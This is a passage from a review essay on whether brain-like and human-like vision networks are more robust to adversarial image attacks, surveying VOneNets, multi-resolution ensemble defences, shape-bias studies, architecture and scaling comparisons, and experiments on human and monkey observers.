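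|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock with uniform noise (0.35) | 63.0% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with uniform noise (0.1) | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training, no special front end | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Uniform noise has the same strength for every unit, and its standard deviation is in brackets. The VOneBlock kept some robustness under PGD at a budget that leaves an ordinary network with none, but it did much worse than adversarial training, although clean accuracy was almost the same. The wavelets with noise did about twice as well as the VOneBlock.

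Su and Kempe conclude that physics can guide robust design as well as neuroscience can. The two front ends differ less than their title suggests, because wavelets, like V1 neurons, respond to patterns of different widths and angles. The experiment mainly shows that measurements from monkeys are unnecessary. Dapello and colleagues' own test with evenly drawn filter settings supports the same conclusion.

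Uniform noise of 0.35 reduced the VOneBlock's clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it reduced the wavelets' clean accuracy from 76.4% to 36.0%. The noise was evidently much weaker relative to the V1 responses, and stronger noise might have made the VOneBlock more robust. The table therefore doesn't show that uniform noise suits wavelets but fails with V1 filters.

AutoAttack includes a version of PGD, so it should normally find at least as many failures as PGD alone. It does for the adversarially trained network, but it leaves the VOneBlock with almost three times as much accuracy as PGD does. Anyone who relied on the AutoAttack column would rank the VOneBlock slightly above adversarial training, although PGD shows that it is far more fragile.

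Some parts of AutoAttack are poorly suited to noisy networks. For example, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change ends very close to the boundary between two labels, where new noise can restore the correct answer. Dapello and colleagues therefore avoided such attacks on their noisy networks.

Hoak and colleagues dropped the VOneNets from their survey because they could not run AutoAttack on them, and suggested that earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness. A failed run gives no robust accuracy, so it leaves that robustness unconfirmed by a standard tool but does not show that it is false. Dapello and colleagues had also already adapted their attack to the networks' noise. The sharp fall in accuracy at larger budgets is better evidence of overestimation.

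Excluding the VOneNets also removed some of the few models in the survey that researchers had deliberately made more brain-like. The weak correlations that remain come mostly from models whose resemblance to the brain was a by-product of other choices.

### Training on monkey and human recordings

*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes a network that learned to classify images and predict the responses of neurons in macaque V1 at the same time, so its shared layers had to keep information useful for both tasks. The network became more robust to distortions such as noise and blur. This is a weaker test than an adversarial attack, because nobody chooses the distortions to fool that particular network.

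Li and colleagues had argued against this kind of training. A network can predict a neuron's activity by stretching, shrinking or mixing the activity of its units, so its representation may differ greatly from the brain's even when the predictions are good. Matching similarities between pictures leaves less of this freedom, so joint training may be a weaker test of whether a brain-like representation brings robustness.

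In 2022 Dapello and colleagues tuned networks to match recordings from a later stage of vision, the macaque inferior temporal cortex. They reported greater adversarial robustness, but not for kinds of objects missing from the recordings. This suggests that the networks learned something about the particular objects rather than a general feature of primate vision.

Human brain recordings have also given modest results. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG combines the activity of very many neurons, so it gives a network much coarser guidance than recordings from single cells. The gains could be small because of this lack of detail, or because brain activity is of little use for training networks to resist attacks.

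### Blur and coarse patterns

A simpler explanation for many of these gains is that brain-like networks rely less on fine detail. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel by four steps and lowers its neighbour by four. Averaging the two pixels removes the change, but it would not if the attacker had raised both. Relying on coarse patterns therefore protects a network against fine-grained attacks, but an attacker who knows this can use coarse changes instead.

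*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks trained to match brain activity become more robust partly because they inherit a bias toward coarse patterns. Attias and colleagues found the same bias in networks trained with pixel similarities. The smallest changes that fooled these networks contained relatively more coarse structure than those that fooled ordinary networks, and their robustness improved most against distortions dominated by fine detail.

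Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect. According to *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, robust networks match the stripe widths preferred by macaque V1 neurons more closely than non-robust networks do. Training against attacks may push networks towards coarser patterns, which could explain why the adversarially trained networks in Dapello and colleagues' survey predicted V1 so well.

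The VOneBlock doesn't fit this explanation as well. If its benefit came from ignoring fine detail, removing the filters for fine stripes should have made the network more robust, but accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 points. Clean accuracy also fell, so the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct under attack barely changed, from 71.3% to 70.6%. Extra blur didn't help and did little harm, and noise accounts for far more of the VOneBlock's robustness.

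Blur also can't explain why Li and colleagues' shuffled mouse data helped, unless the penalty itself encourages coarse processing. Their original experiment did not compare the frequencies used by the networks trained on real and shuffled data. A direct test would be to train a network with a blurred input and no brain data, match its clean accuracy to that of a brain-trained network, and attack both with a method adapted to the blur.

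### Many resolutions and votes across layers

People take in a scene over many glances, because their eyes keep moving and only the centre of gaze is sharp. This inspired the defence in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which has two main parts.

The first gives the network several versions of the same picture at once. As *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* sets out, the defence shrinks the picture to a chosen resolution, adds random noise, enlarges it to its original size and adds noise again:

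xᵢ = enlarge(shrink(x, dᵢ) + noise) + noise

Here dᵢ is the width of the shrunken picture in pixels. With four resolutions, for example, a three-channel colour picture becomes a stack of twelve channels. The published code also shifts the picture slightly and varies its contrast and colours at random.

Shrinking a picture forces an attacker to use coarser patterns. If an attack randomly moves every pixel in a 32 × 32 picture up or down by eight steps, shrinking the picture to 4 × 4 averages each block of 64 pixels and reduces the typical change to one step. To move the small version by eight steps, the attacker has to shift all 64 pixels in each block in the same direction. The same change must also mislead the network at the other resolutions.

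The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the activity in its middle layers still mostly indicates a dog. They therefore trained a classifier on each of several layers. Their method for combining the results, CrossMax, rescales the scores and takes the median across layers to keep one badly fooled layer from determining the answer, as it could with a plain average.

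For example, suppose five layers score "dog" above "car" by 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and −20. The median margin is 2, so the answer stays "dog", whereas the average of −2.3 would change it to "car".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that, without adversarial training, their network matched or exceeded the best published robustness results with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation. Attacks meant to make the network assign a picture to another class added features of that class that people could recognise, whereas attacks on an ordinary network add what looks like noise. They could also use the classifier to generate pictures. These results suggested that the network processed pictures more as people do, and that an attacker could fool it only by changing what the picture showed.

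The re-evaluation by Zhang and other researchers, first titled "Gradient Masking All-at-Once", traced the apparent robustness largely to gradient masking, caused by the random changes to the input and the way the defence combines its layers. Attacks adapted to both features reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to a small fraction of what the original tests found.

The example with five layers shows how a median can mask the gradient. The answer depends only on the layer with the middle lead, so a tiny change in any of the other four has no effect on it. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to fool only that one layer. To adapt, the attacker can calculate the attack's steps from the plain average, which depends on every layer, and then check whether the resulting picture fools the real defence. Averaging gradients over many draws works for the random changes to the input, as it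 did for VOneNets.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's readable attack images are weak evidence that their defence is robust. An attack that averages over many shifts and resolutions favours coarse, consistent changes, which are easier for people to recognise. Similar methods can produce recognisable pictures from CLIP, which doesn't have this defence. A readable attack shows that the network responds to some features that people also see, but a less readable attack may work just as well, as one did against this defence.

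VOneNets held up better under closer testing than the multi-resolution defence, at least against small image changes. A VOneNet keeps much of its advantage when the noise is removed, because the noise shaped what it learned. Much of the multi-resolution defence's apparent strength came from making the attacker's search harder, and this difference in how they rely on randomness may explain the results.

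## Experiments that vary training or architecture

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool and, by some measures, more human-like. If it causes both changes, robustness and human-likeness will rise together in surveys that include adversarially trained models, even if neither affects the other.

### The shared-cause objection

The objection is that adversarial training raises robust accuracy, lowers clean accuracy and raises shape bias, but neither shape bias nor robust accuracy affects the other. Shape bias would still correlate with robustness across a mix of adversarially trained and standard models. But if a researcher made a standard model rely more on shape, its robustness would stay the same.

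A handful of models can create such a correlation. Suppose a survey has 110 standard models and 8 adversarially trained ones, and shape bias is unrelated to robustness within each group. If the adversarially trained models average two standard deviations higher on shape bias and five higher on robustness, the correlation across all 118 models is 0.35, not far below the strongest correlations in the Brain-Score survey.

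The 118 models in the preprint of that survey, by Hoak and colleagues, include at least three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and the preprint reports no analysis that excludes them. The published version also mixes adversarially trained models with others. Both versions include networks trained on stylised pictures, which are photographs repainted in the style of artworks so that texture no longer reveals the object. If stylised training raises shape bias without adding robustness, these networks weaken the correlation. The survey could therefore overstate or understate the real relationship.

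### One network trained in 48 ways

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, none of which used images from outside ImageNet. They measured all the versions on one system with the same image processing. Such details can greatly affect measured shape bias. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the published shape bias of AlexNet was 42.9% in one software implementation and 25.3% in another.

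Among the versions without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy under a PGD attack. Across all 48 versions, clean accuracy did not correlate with accuracy under attack either, although it predicted accuracy on distorted pictures and sketches well. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that neither shape bias nor a preference for coarse or fine detail is enough to predict how well a network copes with unfamiliar inputs in general.

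The table lists nine of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks. Shape bias is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and people average 0.96. The attack budget is 0.5/255, and the last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy under PGD | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 0.21 | 18.4% | 24% |
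| Newer standard recipe | 80.3% | 0.17 | 39.9% | 50% |
| Stylised pictures only | 60.2% | 0.81 | 12.3% | 20% |
| Pictures altered to favour shape | 76.2% | 0.28 | 25.2% | 33% |
| Strong random distortions | 75.8% | 0.52 | 40.4% | 53% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 75.6% | 0.24 | 46.9% | 62% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 74.8% | 0.28 | 53.8% | 72% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 70.4% | 0.48 | 64.4% | 91% |
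| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 5 | 56.1% | 0.69 | 53.6% | 96% |

The newer standard training recipe more than doubled accuracy under attack but slightly reduced shape bias. Two networks in the table have a shape bias of 0.28, but the adversarially trained one is more than twice as accurate under attack. We therefore can't infer much about a network's robustness from its shape bias unless we also know how it was trained.

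The weakest adversarial training in the table raised the share of surviving answers from about a quarter to 62%, while shape bias rose only from 0.21 to 0.24. Stronger training raised shape bias much further but brought smaller gains in the share of surviving answers. If shape bias were the main reason for the robustness, the largest gain in surviving answers should not have come before most of the change in shape bias.

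Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may be best for robustness, because accuracy under attack peaked among adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of around 0.5. A simpler explanation, based on the last column, is that networks with a stronger shape bias lost fewer of their correct answers to the attack but had fewer to begin with. At such a small attack budget, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the remaining gain in robustness.

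The attack was also rather crude, because each of its 40 steps was four times as large as the whole perturbation budget. Every step therefore pushed nearly all pixel values to the edge of the allowed range. A finer search would probably find more failures, so the robust accuracies are best used to compare models.

Gavrikov and Keuper also repeated the spatial-frequency test of Subramanian and colleagues, using 50,000 pictures per condition instead of about 30. With the original scoring, the frequency curves correlated meaningfully with robustness among the adversarially trained networks, but not across all the networks. The adversarially trained networks again differed only in the attack used in training. Gavrikov and Keuper say their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect.

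### Stylised training pictures

Stylised training tests the role of shape more directly because it changes what a network relies on without showing it adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2019. According to Gavrikov and Keuper, Geirhos and colleagues argued that a stronger shape bias may make networks more robust, based on evidence that included better accuracy on pictures with common distortions.

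The network trained only on stylised images has the strongest shape bias of the 48 networks and the lowest accuracy under attack. Its low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because it also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack than the original ResNet-50 did. This is strong evidence that shape bias alone doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples.

Mixing stylised pictures with ordinary ones had a milder effect. It raised accuracy on distorted pictures from 41.1% to 46.9% and accuracy under attack from 18.4% to 22.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The original claim about common distortions therefore holds for the mixture, but the mixture improves accuracy under attack far less than even weak adversarial training does.

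A network also loses useful information if it ignores texture. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) compared two ResNet-18s on 200 ImageNet classes. The correct label was among the shape-biased network's top five for 73.9% of images, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary network. Texture helps identify brain coral, for example, but is a poor guide to a trolleybus, which may have any advertisement painted on its side.

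### Human-like behaviour with and without adversarial training

Adversarial training changes more than shape bias, and not all of the changes bring networks closer to people. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared networks of the same architecture trained with and without it. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, XCiT-S12, with an adversarial training budget of 4/255. The second row gives the share of all pictures with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape.

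| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | XCiT-S12, standard | XCiT-S12, adversarial | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.8% | 63.9% | 82.0% | 72.3% | – |
| Shape answers | 17.4% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
| Rotated pictures | 73.9% | 64.1% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 84.5% |
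| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% |
| Error consistency with people | 0.179 | 0.247 | 0.195 | 0.241 | – |

Both networks became more like people on shape, silhouettes and error consistency. Error consistency rose even though nothing in the training referred to human mistakes. Higher accuracy can't explain the rise, since average accuracy over the special test sets fell in both networks.

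On pictures with reduced contrast, however, the standard ResNet-50 was 17.5 points better than people and the adversarially trained one was 36.8 points worse. Both networks also diverged from people on rotated pictures. Adversarial training makes a network more human-like in some respects and less so in others, which would explain why surveys find both positive and negative correlations between robustness and human-likeness.

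Neural measures can also depend on training. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) compared differently trained copies of one transformer and found that training strongly affected their Brain-Score. The copy with the highest score was trained both adversarially and to recognise rotated pictures. It was also the most resistant to 10-step and 20-step PGD attacks. Brain-likeness and robustness rose together with the architecture fixed, but adversarial training could have caused both.

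### Convolutional networks and transformers

Comparisons of architectures have the same problem, because teams tend to train new designs with new methods. Some early claims that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks came from comparing models whose training also differed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists four adversarially trained versions of a small transformer, ViT-S, all the same size. Their accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 are 36.6%, 37.9%, 39.2% and 44.0%. Comparing the best of these with an older ResNet-50 at 33.2% would suggest that transformers are nearly 11 points more robust.

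In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S in the same way, and the models scored 35.5% and 36.6%. With 5,000 test pictures, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Another team trained two larger models, a convolutional ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B transformer, for 300 passes each through the training pictures, and they scored 55.8% and 56.2%.

Singh and colleagues then trained ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, and ViT-S with the same series of improvements. They also replaced each network's usual patch stem, which cuts the picture into separate squares, with a convolutional stem. A convolutional stem passes several layers of small filters over the picture and shrinks it gradually. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

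| Training, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 passes | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained standard model | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Strong distortions of the training pictures | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

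The improved training added 11 to 14 points to every network, while the gap between the two architectures was at most about 7 points. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T led by 3.2 points under the first training method, trailed by 2.1 under the second and led again under the others. A study that used only one of these methods could have found either architecture more robust, depending on the method.

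Comparing the two networks under the same training isn't entirely fair, because strong distortions helped ConvNeXt-T right away but helped ViT-S only with longer training. ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem led by 7.3 points at 50 passes and by 4.6 at 300. A fairer comparison would find the best training for each architecture within the same amount of computation.

Architecture mattered more under attacks that were not used in training. All the networks were trained against ℓ∞ changes. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, the convolutional stem raised the fully trained ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and ViT-S's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Under the same attack, the transformer from Bai and colleagues reached 41.4% and their ResNet-50 reached 18.2%. ConvNeXt-T with the new stem is a convolutional network and did better than that transformer, so convolution itself can't explain the ResNet-50's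 low accuracy.

Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem (the network's first layers) helps so much. They also didn't measure human-likeness, so their more robust networks may or may not process images in a more human-like way. None of their changes were meant to make the networks more human-like, though. The networks differ greatly in robustness, and the known causes are training and the design of the stem.

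### How far more computation can go

If robustness depends so much on training, enough data and computation might solve the problem without any reference to human vision. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much that would take on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, which in the ideal case of artificial pictures as good as real ones is

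L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times more computation is to roughly triple both N and D.

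The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. With the same computation, a network less than a third as large, trained on more pictures, was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. The largest run reached 73.71% and is the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench mentioned earlier.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. Their record model used more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate is an extrapolation by up to a factor of a billion. It shows that simply scaling up current methods is hopeless, but it doesn't rule out robustness, because a better architecture or training method would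 change the curve.

### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack made their best model misclassify, to find out why accuracy might level off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images. The people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%. The people did much better on the unaltered versions, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain their errors.

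A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model, and some pictures clearly showed another object. The rest showed no clear object. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can therefore break the test's assumption that the correct label stays the same.

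Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore help to explain why nobody can score 100%, but not why the model does worse than people. The original object was still recognisable, by the study's own rule, in 72% of the pictures that fooled the model.

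The human estimate of 90.46% is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the calculation assumes that people would correctly classify every altered picture that the model got right. The attacks also targeted the model, not the people. The estimate's close match to the predicted limit of about 90% may therefore be a coincidence. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and the share of invalid pictures could be quite different for larger photographs.

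### Why a shared cause may not settle the matter

Adversarial training could make a network robust by forcing it to use human-like features. The shared-cause objection instead assumes that the training affects human-likeness and robustness separately. If the features do make the network robust, comparing only models with the same training would hide that effect, because it would remove most of the variation in those features.

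Adversarial training seems to shift networks towards coarse patterns, and Gavrikov and colleagues propose that this shift would make them both harder to fool and more inclined to classify objects by shape. An object's overall shape depends on coarse patterns, while texture consists largely of fine detail. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues also fit this explanation, since fooling their robust model sometimes required an image that people recognised as another object.

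Relying on coarse patterns probably helps networks resist attacks, but it can't be all that adversarial training teaches. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed fine detail from the pictures, the ResNet-50 trained with strong random distortions kept 84% of its clean accuracy on average, the best result of all 48 networks. Its accuracy under attack was only 40.4%, while an adversarially trained network that kept 74% of its clean accuracy reached 66.4% under the same attack.

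The mechanism also leaves open whether relying on shape itself contributes to robustness. A network might become robust because it ignores fragile detail, and develop a shape bias as a side effect. The results with stylised pictures and weak adversarial training favour this view, at least for small attacks, but they don't rule out that robustness depends on some other human-like feature that shape bias doesn't measure.

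Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes human-likeness and adversarial training independently, with the same architecture, data and amount of computation:

| | Human-likeness left alone | Human-likeness changed directly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Ordinary network | Raise it without adversarial examples |
| Adversarial training | Ordinary robust network | Hold it at the level of a standard network |

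If human-like features cause robustness, strengthening them should make a standard network harder to fool, and suppressing them should remove much of the benefit of adversarial training. If they are only a side effect, neither change should affect robustness much. Researchers have tried strengthening them in standard networks several times, using stylised pictures, mouse recordings and the human maps of Linsley and colleagues, and the gains in robustness ranged from none to substantial. None of these experiments suppressed human-like features in an adversarially trained network.

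Researchers could try to train a robust network with low shape bias by adding pictures with conflicting shape and texture to adversarial training and rewarding the network for classifying them by texture. If its shape bias stayed near 0.2 and it still resisted attacks as well as an ordinary robust network, shape bias could not explain the robustness. If robustness fell, they would have to check whether the extra task had simply made training harder. They could train a control network on an equally demanding task that doesn't affect shape bias, adjusting the task's difficulty until both networks had the same clean accuracy.

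## Experiments on human and monkey observers

The idea that human-like networks should be hard to fool assumes that people are hard to fool. This is difficult to test because nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain. Researchers instead attack networks and show the altered pictures to people, or attack a network that predicts the responses of an animal's neurons. These indirect attacks can reveal a weakness, but their failure doesn't show that none exists, because many networks also look fairly robust to attacks that target other networks, as in the patch experiment by Pintor and colleagues.

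### A glimpse of an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 participants each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random high-contrast patterns. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect of altering them is easier to measure. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the attacked networks can't do at all.

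Each attack had to fool ten standard networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Every network began with an extra layer that blurred the picture outside its centre, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet, and people could see the changes. As a control, participants also saw pictures with the same change added upside down. It was just as strong but altered two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the real attack succeeded on 57% to 89%.

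People were less accurate with the real attack than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 comparisons, each covering one person and one pair of labels. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

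In another test, Elsayed and colleagues asked people to choose between two wrong labels. For example, the picture might be an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and the labels cat and dog. People chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the attack did more than make pictures harder to see. The bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. They suggest that feedback in the brain may protect people, or that attacks on networks without feedback don't transfer to a brain that has time to use it. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit and still found more errors with the attack (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). They acknowledge that such a large change to the image may cover up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

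### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested smaller changes, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, in three experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants could look at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked before picking the one that looked more like a given class.

In the most convincing experiment, people compared two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They judged which version looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. Their choices depended on the question, so they can't simply have picked the sharper or less distorted version each time.

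At 2/255, people in this experiment picked the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. If the attack determined some of the choices and the rest were random, it determined 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People's bias grew with the budget but averaged only 5 to 7 points across all four budgets. People who had to name a single altered picture made few errors even at 16/255, so the attacks shifted people's judgments slightly without changing what they saw in the picture.

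The kind of network used to generate the attack had some effect on people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a transformer with a convolutional network of nearly equal accuracy. In separate tests, both biased people slightly (52.5% and 51.5%), with no significant difference between them. But when people saw the two networks' versions side by side, they clearly favoured the transformer's. The transformer had a somewhat stronger shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), and its changes contained more edges. Two networks are too few to show that shape bias caused the preference.

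People and networks also have difficulty with some of the same pictures. According to *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, pictures that people recognise quickly are harder to attack than pictures that take several seconds to recognise. Defences also help more on the quickly recognised pictures. The measure was accuracy over a range of attack budgets, so pictures that networks often misclassify without any attack score lower. The result may therefore reflect ordinary difficulty as well as a shared weakness to attacks.

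Researchers have also tested whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. Zhou and Firestone argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can, even for images that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues reply in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and networks was weak and partly came from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. It fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Guessing that a network labelled a patch of static as a robin is also different from mistaking the static for a robin.

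### How far an attack can push a single neuron

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked a monkey's neurons instead of people's answers. They defined a neuron's sensitivity as

average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r(x) is the response to picture x and σ is the standard deviation of the response across many unaltered pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack shifts the response by about as much as it normally varies from one picture to another.

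The researchers recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while it saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. To find good attacks, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recordings and ran PGD on this model. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, refitted the model to the new responses and repeated the procedure over six days. Between days two and six, the effect of an ℓ2 change of size 1 grew 2.7-fold.

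Units near the output of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The comparison favours the monkey, because Guo and colleagues had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the brain. A better attack could only make the monkey's sites look more sensitive.

Some of these changes are tiny. An ℓ2 change of size 1, spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, moves each pixel value by two-thirds of a brightness step. Fifty people who saw pairs of pictures in quick succession could tell whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

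With a change of about 4 on average, pictures from a category that barely activated a site produced as strong a response as pictures from its favourite category. With a change of 10, they produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the sites' favourite categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how perception can seem stable when the responses of single neurons are so easy to change. Perception may be less robust than people think, or the brain may correct the errors by combining the responses of many neurons.

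The experiment undermines the belief that single neurons in the brain are more robust than units in the best networks, but it doesn't show that the monkey would mistake a dog for a crab. Each attack targeted only one site. As in a linear classifier, small shifts in thousands of neurons would change a decision only if most of them pushed it towards the same wrong answer.

### When a robust network guides the change

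Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes guided by neural networks affect how people classify pictures. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The changes were generated with a standard ResNet-50 or with versions adversarially trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1, 3 or 10.

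With a budget of 30, changes from the network trained with a budget of 3 stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This targeted attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%). Changes from the standard network at the same budget had almost no effect, as did blending in a photograph of the target animal.

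The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The ℓ2 sizes in the first two rows are calculated on the assumption that the attack changes every value by the full budget.

| Networks that guided the change | Viewing time | ℓ2 size | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard networks | 63–71 ms | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
| Several standard networks | Unlimited | 3.5 | 52% favour the expected picture, not 50% |
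| One standard network | 200 ms | 30 | Almost none |
| One robust network | 200 ms | 30 | About 90% no longer name the original |

The results hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing can't explain the large effect in the last row. This also counts against the idea that extra time for feedback protects people, at least for changes of this kind.

A separately trained copy of the robust network needed a change only about half as large as people did for the same effect. People were harder to fool, but perhaps less than twice as hard, because changes probably transfer more easily between near-identical networks than from a network to a person.

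These people were fooled only if the altered picture still shows the original animal. Guo and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, had objected that Elsayed and colleagues' budget was too large, because with an ℓ2 budget above 20 anyone can change a person's answer by pasting in another object. A budget of 30 can replace a square of about 58 × 58 pixels, or 7% of the picture, if the new values typically differ from the old by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Lee and DiCarlo worked on both Guo and colleagues' study and this one, and by their earlier standard a budget of 30 is too large.

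A person who reports a cat may just be describing cat-like features the attack has drawn into the picture, as in some of the invalid pictures Bartoldson and colleagues found. Gaziv and colleagues reply, in effect, that their changes are far more efficient than blending two photographs, but they didn't compare them with pasting.

A change of 30 is also about five times the ℓ2 distance that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows, so the 90% figure doesn't show that people would fail at the budgets researchers use to rank classifiers. People clearly resist attacks on standard networks much better than those networks do, but nobody knows how well they would resist an attack designed with full knowledge of a human brain.

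### Pictures that look the same to a model

Gaziv and colleagues' result suggests that robust networks respond to some of the same features as people. A stricter test, using model metamers, is whether the networks also ignore the same differences. A model metamer, the reverse of an adversarial example, is a picture that produces nearly the same activity in the network as another picture, even though the two may look completely different to people.

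For example, suppose a layer adds two numbers and passes on only the sum. The inputs (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, so they are metamers for that layer, and every later layer responds to them identically. If people rely on the difference between the two inputs, the network has discarded information that human vision keeps.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by recording a network's activity at one layer for a natural picture, then repeatedly adjusting random noise to bring the activity it produced closer to that recording. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than between two random pictures and the network gave it the same label as the natural picture. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

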